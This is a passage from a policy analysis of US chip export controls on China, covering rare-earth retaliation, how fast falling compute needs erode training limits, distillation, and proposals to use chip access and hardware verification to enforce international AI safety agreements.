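China can also retaliate without an announcement, by issuing fewer licences for the seven rare earths it controlled in April 2025. Hsiao (2026), in *China's magnet exports hit record highs*, found that total exports of rare-earth magnets reached a record in the first half of 2026, while Beijing held back shipments to the United States and, from January, restricted those to Japan. The slow shipments began before the remote-access rule, so they are not a response to it, but they show how Beijing could respond. They also make it harder for American buyers to stockpile against a complete ban.

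Finally, Beijing may be waiting to retaliate. A former Chinese diplomat told Reuters that China had learned to fulfil its promises step by step, which leaves it something to withhold if Washington becomes tougher. It could retaliate when the suspensions expire in January. If it renews them while the remote-access rule remains in force, the case for mutual deterrence will be much weaker.

### Controls that a government can trade away

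Stan describes an unwritten bargain behind the truce, in which Washington imposes no new technology restrictions and China keeps exporting minerals. Such a bargain weakens controls even before anyone lifts them, because companies and allies start planning for their removal.

The suspension of the Affiliates Rule, for example, will have given listed Chinese firms 14 months to prepare for its return. A firm that owns 60% of a subsidiary could escape the rule by selling 11 percentage points to a friendly investor. An American exporter has to decide whether to keep paying for ownership checks that may become compulsory in January or may never be needed. An ally considering a similar rule has to consider whether Washington will still want it after the next summit.

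Defenders of such bargains can reply that leverage is useful only if a government is willing to bargain with it. Bessent said in September that he was exploring "a bigger deal as opposed to just a series of smaller things". If the United States could secure reliable mineral supplies by giving up a control that hardly affects the compute gap, it would be foolish to refuse.

This reply works for controls that a government imposes to trade away, as the 2025 restrictions on design software may have been. It works less well for a control that is valuable because it lasts, such as the ban on EUV machines, since China could keep the machines even if the deal later failed. Outsiders often cannot tell which kind a control is, so trading one raises doubts about the others. Congress could reduce those doubts by writing the most important limits into law, as the proposed ban on Blackwell sales would.

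Bargaining with controls also gives each side a reason to create more of them. Washington suspended the Affiliates Rule after China introduced new restrictions that it could suspend in return. Both governments may conclude that they should have new controls to give up at the next summit.

### When retaliation costs too much

Let *G* be what the controlling government thinks a control's contribution to the compute gap is worth, *X* the cost of retaliation if it comes, and *π* the chance that it comes. The government has reason to keep the control only if:

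*πX* < *G*

If a control has a benefit of 10 and retaliation would do 40 in harm, the government should keep the control only if the chance of retaliation is below 25%. If the harm falls to 20, it can accept a chance of up to 50%. The chance depends partly on how much retaliation would hurt China, since its rare earth exporters would lose sales and their customers would start paying for refineries elsewhere.

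This may explain why Washington shelved the Affiliates Rule but went ahead with the remote-access rule. The Affiliates Rule affected the compute gap only indirectly. Stan cites a forecast from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, suggesting that foreign data centres would provide nearly a third of China's advanced compute. If China lost all of that and could not replace it, the compute gap would grow by about half. But the scandal over Nvidia and Megaspeed had also changed the politics in Washington, so officials may not have made this calculation.

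New refineries would lower *X*, while new mines alone would do little as long as their ore went to China for processing. The measure of supplier power that Clayton and colleagues use, which depends on the logarithm of the share left after a cut-off, gives a rough idea of how quickly China's hold would weaken:

| China's share of processing | Its power compared with today |
|---|---|
| 90% | 100% |
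| 75% | 60% |
| 50% | 30% |

The early gains are the largest, so the United States would benefit long before it became independent. As with chips, the formula is too optimistic if many buyers turn to the other suppliers at once, for example because Japan and Europe have lost their Chinese supplies too. The average share can also be misleading, because if the new plants refined common rare earths but no dysprosium, China would keep its control over the magnets that need it.

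Natalucci and Rebucci report estimates that meaningful independence from China in rare-earth processing is at least half a decade away (2031 or later), even under optimistic assumptions about investment. They put China 5 to 10 years from making its own EUV machines or advanced design software (2031 to 2036). If new refineries open before China has these tools, the United States can keep its chip controls at less risk. If China gets the tools first, the controls will be less effective, and less retaliation will be needed to make Washington give them up. China's hold on minerals is strongest now, so Beijing has reason to demand concessions before the new refineries open.

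## How long a chip limit lasts as AI needs less computing power

Even if China never retaliated, chip controls would weaken as AI developers learned to do more with each chip. A country that lacks the compute to train a given model today may be able to train an equally capable one in two years on the same chips.

The effect of falling computing needs depends on the purpose of the controls. A government may want to keep the target's models from reaching a fixed capability, such as carrying out a serious cyberattack without human help. Or it may want to keep those models behind the best ones, however good the best become. As training needs less computing power, controls eventually fail at the first aim, but they can still achieve the second.

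### The lifetime of a fixed limit

Suppose a capability needs *G* times as much compute as the target has. Better methods divide that need by *a* each year, while the target's compute grows by a factor of *h*. After *t* years the shortfall is *G*/(*ah*)ᵗ, and the limit ends when this reaches 1:

*t* = ln *G* / (ln *a* + ln *h*)

A limit that leaves the target with a tenth of the compute it needs lasts 1.3 years if the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 each year and the target's compute doubles each year. If methods never improved (*a* = 1), the limit would last 3.3 years.

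The lifetime depends on the logarithm of *G*, so a government would have to raise *G* from 10 to 100 to double the lifetime. The formula also assumes that the target learns about better methods immediately. If the target always learns about them six months late, the limit in the example lasts 1.6 years instead of 1.3.

### How much less compute training needs each year

The best-known estimate of *a*, about 3, comes from a 2024 study that used data from 2012 to 2023 and covered only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes later training stages. For each benchmark score it considers, it fits a line to the models that reached the score with less compute than any earlier model. The compute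 needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold a year on a weighted average.

This measurement suits the formula because it tracks how soon others can match what a developer has already done. But the individual lines range from a 2-fold to a 30,000-fold fall per year. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* objected that developers may tune newer models to the benchmarks, and that reasoning models shift some of the computing from training to use. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* forecasts a 20-fold fall in the following year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

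Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* guesses that the computing power needed to reach a given AI capability falls by a factor of 10 each year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. The published estimates it cites range from 1.1 to 300, partly because developers often keep their training compute secret and models master most benchmarks too quickly to show a long trend. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also gives a median of about 10, but calls its method quite unreliable.

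*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares old and new model designs in small training experiments. Epoch AI calculates that the results imply a lower rate of improvement for large training runs, 2.2 times a year. The experiments leave out improvements in training data, which Epoch AI thinks may explain most of the progress.

The table shows how long a limit would last on each estimate if the target's compute doubles every year:

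| Yearly fall in the compute needed (*a*) | Basis | Lifetime if *G* = 10 | Lifetime if *G* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No improvement | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
| 2.2 | Small training experiments | 1.5 years | 3.1 years |
| 3 | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 10 | Epoch AI's best guess | 0.8 years | 1.5 years |
| 20 | MIRI's expectation | 0.6 years | 1.2 years |
| 60 | MIRI's higher measurement | 0.5 years | 1.0 years |

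At the higher rates, slowing the growth of the target's compute achieves little. If *a* is 10, stopping that growth completely extends the limit from nine months to a year. If *a* is 3, it extends the limit from 1.3 years to 2.1.

A tenfold shortfall is realistic for individual companies. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers Minimax and Zhipu AI combined. For China as a whole, *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites data that put the country's share at 1.12 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or about one in 18.

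That national figure is a poor guide to *G*, because nobody trains a model on all the world's chips. If a capability needs 200,000 chips, China already has enough, and the limit holds only while different companies own those chips. The Chinese government could overcome the limit by pooling the chips for one developer, although connecting chips in different places would make training slower and harder.

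### Falling prices and falling loss

Neither of two widely reported measurements from late 2026 gives a newer value of *a*, though both seem to. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. In less than 18 months from January 2025, the cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents.

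This is the price of using a finished model, which may be low because the developer spent more on training or because competitors forced the price down. Roodman and Bye find that prices fall 75-fold a year when models first reach a score, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance.

The other measurement is pretraining loss, which shows how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports this loss for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on the company's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed these data for the evaluation group METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* and found that the logarithmic measure of loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

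Better methods and larger training runs would both lower the loss, and the trend alone doesn't show how much each contributed. A forum comment by gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, attributes the recent rate to OpenAI applying two years of research at once, after failing to scale up pretraining for two years. If so, the rate would not last. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

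Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage in which models practise tasks and learn from the results. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A country could therefore pass a dangerous threshold without improving pretraining.

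### Why the leader can stay ahead

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of cheaper training. More developers can afford to train a model with a given capability (the access effect), and every developer can get a better model for the same money (the performance effect). A developer with more compute than its rivals therefore keeps reaching new capabilities first, even as older ones spread.

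Suppose the leader has ten times the target's compute, efficiency improves tenfold a year, and the leader's compute grows fourfold a year. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* finds that Anthropic's compute spending is growing at that fourfold rate. The leader's effective compute, meaning its compute multiplied by the efficiency of its methods, then grows 40-fold a year. It passed the target's present level ln 10/ln 40 = 0.62 years ago, or seven and a half months.

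If the target's compute also grows fourfold a year, the target stays seven and a half months behind for as long as these rates last. If its compute only doubles each year, the ratio rises from 10 to 40 in two years and the lag grows to a year. Slowing the growth of the target's compute matters much more for this aim than for a fixed limit.

A shorter lag does not by itself mean that the controls are failing. With the same tenfold compute ratio, the target would be eleven months behind if efficiency improved threefold a year instead of tenfold. Faster progress shortens the lag but leaves the ratio unchanged.

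Some algorithmic improvements may help most when a developer has a lot of compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. According to Epoch AI, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in training runs of 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If newer methods behave similarly, a developer with less compute gains less from them. But these experiments were tiny compared with frontier training runs, and a tenfold difference in compute may be too small for the effect to matter much.

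Pilz and colleagues also name several limits to the leader's advantage. Performance on some tasks has a ceiling, so extra compute eventually adds little and others can catch up. Software that reads handwritten digits, for example, has been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s. A leader that publishes its model's weights gives everyone the same capability without their having to train a model. Theft has a similar effect. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) warn in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that methods a company has discovered but not yet used can also leak.

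The most serious objection is that a lead may not protect anyone. Leaders can use better models to find and fix software flaws before attackers exploit them with weaker models, but Pilz and colleagues think attackers may have a large advantage in areas such as biotechnology. If a model can help someone make a dangerous pathogen, a better model elsewhere does little to reduce the danger. Controls can then only give people time to prepare, and the lifetime formula gives a rough idea of how much.

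### How far behind Chinese models are

American companies have developed every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's capabilities index since 2023. Chinese models have trailed them by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. The average is close to the seven and a half months in the example, but this may be a coincidence, because *a* is so uncertain and the calculation ignores copying.

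Open-weight models, many of the best of which are Chinese, were closer to the best closed models. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that they had trailed by an average of four months since January. The gap in scores was about the same as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

These figures measure how long ago the leaders had the ability that the followers have now. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* contrasts this with the forward-looking gap, the time the followers will need to reach the leaders' present level. The lifetime formula estimates the forward-looking gap, which is longer than the backward-looking one whenever the leaders' compute is growing faster than the followers'. The forward-looking gap is nine months with the figures in the example and a target whose compute doubles each year.

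The gap also changes over time. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a cycle in which one company jumps ahead with a new approach, such as reasoning, and others work out how and catch up. A measurement just before the next jump will make the followers look closer than they usually are.

In May 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled the best American models on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). But Kimi K3 did much worse than the best closed models in the simulated network attack mentioned earlier, so Amodei's estimate may have been right about cyberattacks even though the general benchmarks seemed to contradict it.

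### Distillation

A developer can catch up with less compute through distillation, which means collecting a stronger model's answers to many questions and training its own model to give similar ones. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the stronger model's capabilities with 3% of the training compute, according to Epoch AI. If the stronger model is American, American chips produce its answers, so a Chinese developer benefits from those chips without importing or renting any.

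In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), an American official said Washington considered distillation the main reason for China's progress, while two people who knew the Chinese developers called it one of several reasons. Chinese officials reportedly defended it as a standard technique.

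Some evidence supports the more modest view. Epoch AI notes that several studies tried to exclude distilled models and still found that the compute needed for a given capability falls very fast. DistilBERT is also a small model from a much earlier period, so its savings may not apply to frontier systems. MIRI's estimates of *a* probably include some of the effect of distillation already, so adding the full effect to them would count that part twice.

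Distillation is better for catching up than for overtaking, because the follower needs a stronger model to copy. Chip controls cannot prevent distillation. American companies can make it harder by blocking suspicious accounts or by keeping their best models private for longer, though they lose customers either way.

### Running models after a threshold has fallen

A country that has trained, copied or downloaded a capable model still needs chips to run it. Reasoning models write long intermediate steps before they answer, and agents can work on one task for hours, so running models takes up a growing share of compute.

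Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argued that this shift would undermine rules based on the size of training runs, including export controls. He also thought pretraining might be reaching its limits, which OpenAI's 2026 figures contradict. His main point holds for rules that apply only above a certain amount of training compute. But chip controls limit the total number of chips, regardless of use, so even after failing to keep a country from having a model, they can still restrict how widely the country uses it.

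If two countries have the same model and one has ten times as many chips, it can run about ten times as many copies. That ratio doesn't change as the model gets cheaper to run, because it gets cheaper for both countries. In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, Tabarrok (2026) argues similarly that open models threaten the leading companies less than it seems, because frontier models are also getting cheaper to run.

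Even a country with a small share of the world's chips could run many AI agents. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives an upper estimate of nearly 2 billion agents that could soon be running worldwide, if they use cheap models. A country with one in 18 of the world's chips could run about 110 million of them. Having fewer agents would be a disadvantage in scientific research or the wider economy, where more agents can do more work, but a cyberattack would need only a tiny fraction of that number. Limits on the quantity of chips are therefore useful mainly for keeping a lead, and do little to prevent harms that a few copies of a model could cause.

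Chip controls work best if they cover the right parts. Beijing already steers companies towards running their models on Chinese chips. The speed at which a model generates answers depends heavily on memory bandwidth, so controls on high-bandwidth memory should become more important as running models takes up more of the world's compute.

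## Using chip access to enforce AI safety agreements

The controls described so far protect a lead over China. Governments could also use their control of the chip supply to make AI development safer, by allowing frontier chips to be sold only to countries and companies that accept rules on dangerous projects. Anyone who refused or broke the rules would get no new chips, and their existing ones would become outdated within a few years.

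Several researchers have worked out what such an agreement might look like. They disagree most about whether China should be part of it.

### Agreements led by the United States and its allies

The closest model for using chip access to enforce AI safety agreements is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Article III forbids members to export nuclear material or processing equipment to states that do not follow safeguards written by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which also inspects nuclear sites. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a similar Secure Chips Agreement. Its members would refuse to export large quantities of advanced AI chips to any state that did not follow the safeguards of a new International AI Agency.

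To comply, a state would have to regulate its largest training runs. When Belfield wrote, several governments were using a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Companies planning a run above that threshold would tell the government in advance, assess the risks, guard the model against theft and let outsiders test it. The agency would also help spread the benefits of AI, as the IAEA does for nuclear energy. A state that lost access to chips could regain it by complying again.

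The agreement would need only the five supplier states to take part. Many steps in making AI chips have between one and three manufacturers, compared with between 6 and 59 for each item on the international list of dual-use nuclear goods. Belfield expects the agency's members to be American allies, without China, because of general antagonism, China's objections to the existing chip controls and fear of espionage.

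Members would first set up a registry of advanced chips, which could rely on reports from just six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta). They would then introduce random audits, followed by security features in the chips themselves, and only then threaten to withhold chips. This could take a long time, as it did for the IAEA, whose standard inspection agreement came thirteen years after the agency's founding.

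*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) gives more weight to what members get in return for their commitments. Members would regulate frontier AI at home, keep dangerous systems and the chips to build them from non-members, and share the benefits of AI with poorer countries, perhaps as cheap access to models, computing capacity or cash. O'Keefe warns that a country must not be able to collect these benefits, then leave the agreement and keep the chips and model weights.

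Access to a model hosted abroad meets this requirement better than a shipment of chips, because the supplier can end access on the day the country leaves the agreement. But this also makes hosted access less attractive. European governments disliked this kind of dependence when Anthropic had to switch off its models in June 2026.

Experts from an international body would inspect members, and members would evaluate each other, as they do in the Financial Action Task Force, which sets anti-money-laundering standards. Powerful members would also use their intelligence services. A state that broke the rules would risk expulsion and the loss of frontier hardware and software. O'Keefe thinks this works best while private companies build most frontier AI, because governments may be lenient with their own projects.

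### Agreements to halt dangerous development

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button" that would stop all training above a ceiling, such as 10²⁵ operations. Chips would have built-in limits, factories would have production quotas, and exporters would need a licence for each buyer. An international council would set the limits, national agencies would enforce them, and auditors would check factories and data centres. An expert panel would lower the ceiling as training became more efficient.

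Al Ramiah and colleagues borrow the NPT's idea of trading restrictions on dangerous uses for access to safe ones. On those terms, 191 states have joined the treaty. Al Ramiah and colleagues also concede that it is weak against determined governments, such as North Korea's, which announced its withdrawal in 2003.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, written for MIRI by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), sets out a draft agreement with China as a founding member. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped, the next competitor might need a couple of years, so the two countries would also have to restrain everyone else.

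The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. The draft would also restrict research into better training methods, because such methods would otherwise make the limit useless. It acknowledges that the United States would give up its lead and that governments do not yet want such an agreement.

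| Proposal | Members | Main requirements | Who checks | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield | Supplier states and other US allies, probably without China | Regulate the largest training runs and track chips | International AI Agency | No advanced chips until the state complies |
| O'Keefe | US and democratic allies at first, open to most states | Regulate frontier AI, share benefits, restrict non-members | International inspectors, other members, intelligence services | Expulsion and loss of hardware and software |
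| Al Ramiah and colleagues | As many states as possible | No training above a ceiling, limits on chip production | International body, national agencies, independent auditors | Loss of licences, disabled chips, trade restrictions |
| Scher and colleagues | US and China, then other states | No training above 10²⁴ operations, limits on research | Joint technical body, plus separate American and Chinese checks | Sanctions, then stronger action to disrupt the project |

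Withholding chips is the main punishment in the first two proposals, but that threat would do much less to make the United States and China comply with an agreement between them. The United States does not need Chinese chips, and China makes some of its own. Each would comply only if it believed it was safer under the agreement than in an AI race.

### When a party would rather race

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) models this choice. The guarantees come from a secure processor that sits beside the AI chip in a tamper-proof case. The processor could prove to outsiders what the chip has computed, or stop the chip from running forbidden computations.

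Two rival powers have an agreement, and keeping it is worth 1 to each. If one secretly breaks it, the other does the same on finding out, and they race. Let *U* be the value of winning the race, *d* the chance that it ends in a catastrophe for both, and *f* the chance that the first to defect wins if there is no catastrophe. Losing and catastrophe both count as 0. Breaking the agreement is then worth *U*(1 − *d*)*f*, so each party keeps to it if:

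*U*(1 − *d*)*f* < 1

Suppose staying in the agreement is worth 1, winning is worth 1.5, and the risk of catastrophe is 10%. A party that expects to win 60% of the time by defecting first values defection at 0.81, so it stays. At 80%, defection is worth 1.08, so the party leaves. Defection becomes the better choice when the party's expected chance of winning is above about 74%.

| Value of winning (*U*) | Highest safe *f* if the risk of catastrophe is 5% | If it is 10% | If it is 30% |
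|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 70% | 74% | 95% |
| 2 | 53% | 56% | 71% |
| 3 | 35% | 37% | 48% |

Two equal rivals each win half the time if neither has a head start. So when *U* is 2 and the risk is 10%, even a small head start is enough to break the agreement. When *U* is 3, no agreement would last at any of these risks.

Aarne and Petrie base their 10% on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, whose median estimate of the probability of an outcome as bad as human extinction was at least 5%. They assume that an uncontrolled race would be more dangerous than that. Their value for *U* has less support. They say *U* would be between 2 and 10 if states valued extra territory and resources in proportion to the amount, and they choose 1.5 as a compromise between that range and the value for states indifferent to any gain. *U* could easily be higher than 1.5 for a government that wanted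 dominance for its own sake.

If the risk of catastrophe is above 1 − 1/*U*, defection never pays, however large the head start. For *U* = 1.5 that is one third. (The paper gives the limit as 1/*U*, or two thirds, which is a slip in the algebra.)

In the model, losing to a rival is also no better than catastrophe, which makes racing look worse than it probably is. If losing were worth 0.3, the dividing line in the first example would fall from 74% to 68%. Leaders will also act on the risk they believe in, so a president who dismisses the danger will see little reason to stay in the agreement, whatever researchers estimate.

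### Monitored chips and chips that enforce rules

An agreement's design can change a head start more easily than any other part of this model. Aarne and Petrie compare two designs. In one, each side's chips report what they compute but don't stop the owner from breaking the rules. In the other, the chips block forbidden computations, and only a large majority of the members can change the chips' instructions.

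The second design may give a defector a longer head start, even though it sounds safer. If one country secretly finds a way around the built-in restrictions, its rival may discover this and still need months to unlock its own chips. Under the reporting design, the rival can respond at once, so the first defector's chance of winning (*f*) stays closer to one half. In the illustration, defection is worth 0.74 when *f* is 55% and 1.08 when it is 80%. With those values, the agreement would hold under monitoring alone but not under built-in rules.

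If an agreement that relies on monitoring fails, both sides would have large numbers of unrestricted chips ready, so the AI race could be sudden and very dangerous. Fear of such a race might help keep the agreement in place, but a miscalculation would do more harm.

Rules built into chips would be more stable if a few hours of forbidden computing could bring decisive victory, because nobody could respond in time. In April 2025, Aarne and Petrie thought such a quick victory was implausible, but rapid progress in AI could change that judgement.

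### What inspectors could check now

In July 2026 Koopmanschap and Barten divided verification into three tasks: keeping known data centres within the rules, bringing all new chips into such data centres, and finding hidden chips. They consider the first two technically feasible today.

Inspectors with permanent access could watch a known data centre through cameras, measure its power use and network traffic, and rerun some of its declared computations. If they still had doubts, they could cut the power. They could also track new chips from the factory, because so few companies make and package them. As a last resort, governments could halt production. Monitoring data centres and tracking chips both become more expensive as a violation requires less compute, because more people can commit one, but there is no particular amount of compute below which either becomes impossible.

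Satellites can help find hidden chips. They can reliably spot data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for 10,000 H100-equivalents, because data centres of that size need large cooling plants. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single study, whose software found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it.

The table compares what an outsider could see with how quickly each site could pass the proposed training limits. It assumes that each chip sustains 40% of a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second:

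| H100-equivalents | What an outsider could see | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Large cooling plant | 3 days | 29 days |
| 1,000 | Air-cooled chillers like a hospital's | 29 days | 10 months |
| 100 | Equipment that fits in a 12-metre container | 10 months | 8 years |
| 16 | Almost nothing | 5 years | 50 years |

A data centre too small for satellites to identify could therefore break MIRI's proposed limit in a month. As training becomes more efficient, even smaller sites become a concern. If the computation needed to train a given model falls threefold a year, then in two years 16 chips could take under seven months to train a model as capable as one that needs 10²⁴ operations today. This is why Scher and colleagues want to restrict research as well as chips.

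Sales records, building permits and whistleblowers could also reveal some of the smaller sites. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million to remain unaccounted for after further work. They cannot rule out a government concealing a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although a site near the top of that range would be difficult to hide.

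Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, which give the most detail on monitoring known data centres. This leaves a large gap, because a country could submit to every inspection and still train a forbidden model at a secret site. The comparison does not cover how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, or whether governments would accept such intrusive monitoring.

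Both sides would also have to trust the equipment. Aarne and Petrie suggest fitting each chip with two security processors, one from each bloc, and locking the chip if their outputs differ. Inspectors could also take apart one device in every thousand. If 1,000 devices had been tampered with, inspectors would have a 63% chance of examining at least one of them, but if only 100 had been, the chance would be under 10%. Sampling would help against a large secret training project, but stealing a finished model might require only one compromised device.

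### How denial works against a later agreement

Chip controls aimed at China make these checks harder, because they give China a reason to build a supply chain that foreigners cannot see. Belfield's registry would begin with six American and Taiwanese companies, none of which would report Huawei's output. Epoch AI estimates that output at 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, enough to fill 88 sites of the smallest size that satellites can reliably find.

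If China later joined an agreement, inspectors would have to work in the factories of SMIC and CXMT as well as TSMC's. They would need China's permission, after the United States had spent years trying to keep equipment from SMIC and CXMT. If China stayed out, the threat to withhold chips would become less effective as China's own chips improved.

Suppose imported chips are worth *E* to a country beyond what it can do with its own, and it loses *S* by following the safety rules. Let *b* be the country's estimate of the chance that it will receive the chips if it complies. It has reason to accept the rules if *bE* > *S*. With invented values of 40 for *E* and 20 for *S*, *b* must be above 50%. If better domestic chips reduce *E* to 25, the threshold rises to 80%.

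Belfield acknowledges that his agreement would encourage smuggling and domestic chipmaking, but points out that existing controls already do. He adds that the agreement would give China a way to regain access, which the 2024 controls did not. This is a fair defence of conditional access, but it does not address the damage that denial does beforehand, when *E* is falling and China has nothing to gain from good conduct. O'Keefe concedes that a successful Chinese chip industry would seriously weaken his framework unless China were a member.

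The threat of losing access to American chips has more force against countries without an advanced AI chip industry of their own. The United Arab Emirates, India and Malaysia could not replace American chips soon, so attaching safety conditions to chip sales might influence them for years. But they are not the countries closest to building the most dangerous systems.

### Time and bargaining power

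Supporters of denying China chips can answer that China would have little interest in an agreement if it could already buy all the chips it wanted. Belfield argues that keeping the controls preserves the option of attaching safety conditions later. Meanwhile, governments could build a chip registry and test the hardware that an agreement would need.

The race model supports part of this argument. Suppose denial raises the American chance of winning an open race from 60% to 80%, again with *U* at 1.5 and a 10% risk of catastrophe. The value of racing falls from 0.54 to 0.27 for China, which should make China more willing to sign. But it rises from 0.81 to 1.08 for the United States, so an agreement that treats both countries equally no longer appeals to the United States. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the weaker side could offer concessions. A deal worth 1.2 to the United States and 0.8 to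 China would leave both better off than racing.

Denying China chips may therefore help Washington get better terms in an agreement, but it may also make Washington less likely to seek one. This advantage shrinks as China makes more of its own chips, so if Washington waits for the best moment to negotiate, it may miss it. Scher and colleagues warn that delay also makes verification harder, because chips spread and supply chokepoints weaken.

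The time gained through export controls is valuable only if someone uses it. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) criticises governments that give up safety rules to stay ahead. If a rival gains the same dangerous capabilities a few months later, those governments have accepted permanent risks for a temporary benefit. This objection applies to export controls only when they accompany faster and less careful AI development at home. Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average, which is long enough to fix some software flaws but very little time to negotiate a treaty.

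### Several layers of control

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that governments should stop relying on chips alone. Smuggling weakens the controls, better algorithms reduce the need for compute, and countries increasingly benefit from spreading AI through their economies as well as from having the best model. The paper proposes adding limits on training compute, restrictions on who can query powerful models and at what scale, and checks on who uses them through the cloud.

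Chatham House somewhat overstates the case against chip controls. It accepts that they have limited Chinese companies' computing power, and Huawei cannot yet make up the shortfall. But the additional layers of control would help where a foreign company rents chips or uses a hosted model, because a cloud provider can ask what the customer is doing and stop the work, while a customs officer can only stop a shipment.

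Layers of control protect best when they fail for different reasons. If three layers each independently stopped half of all attempts, one attempt in eight would succeed. But a country that owned its chips and ran a downloaded model could avoid controls on both cloud providers and hosted models. It would face a limit on training compute only if it had agreed to one and inspectors could check. For China, the additional layers therefore depend on an agreement as much as conditional chip sales do.

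Chatham House also wants governments to adopt the layers together, because users will look for the country with the weakest rules. Joint adoption raises the problems of supplier cooperation again. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) finds that it is difficult to keep shared export controls working if a member later decides to break the agreement.

### Safety conditions in the current rules

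US rules already attach many conditions to chip sales. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists the certifications for H200 sales, but none of them limits what a buyer may train or requires the buyer to test a model for dangerous abilities. The laboratory tests of the chips only confirm that they are what the exporter says they are. A buyer could meet every condition and then train a model that helps people make biological weapons.

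The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave a mainly commercial reason for allowing the sales. Its head, Jeffrey Kessler, said they would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The remote-access rule of November 2026 distinguishes between uses by exempting recommender systems, but BIS does not offer easier access to companies that develop AI more carefully.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes making market access conditional on safety, with verification hardware built into the chips. Manufacturers would gain customers, and governments would gain oversight. The paper cites two precedents for conditional market access: the AI Diffusion Rule and the US government's 15% share of revenue from some chip sales to China. These show that Washington can attach conditions to sales, but they are weaker evidence that it would enforce a safety condition, which would bring in no revenue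 and might drive customers away from Nvidia.

A modest version would need few new institutions. BIS could require buyers of large numbers of chips to report their biggest training runs and share the results of safety tests. American companies would probably have to accept the same rule, or foreign governments would see it as another way to hold their countries back.

### Whether China would believe an offer of access

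China has seen the United States tighten its chip export rules, loosen them and move to tighten them again within two years. Chatham House calls recent American policy "inconsistent and mercurial". The proposed ban on Blackwell sales would also prevent the president from offering those chips in return for safety commitments.

Even a genuine offer of chip access may attract little interest. *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026), published the day BIS released the H200 rule, cites a comment by White House adviser David Sacks that China was "rejecting" the chip. Beijing may have wanted to protect Huawei, or doubted that the supply would last. A safety agreement would have to overcome both problems, probably by offering newer chips under a commitment that a later president could not easily withdraw.

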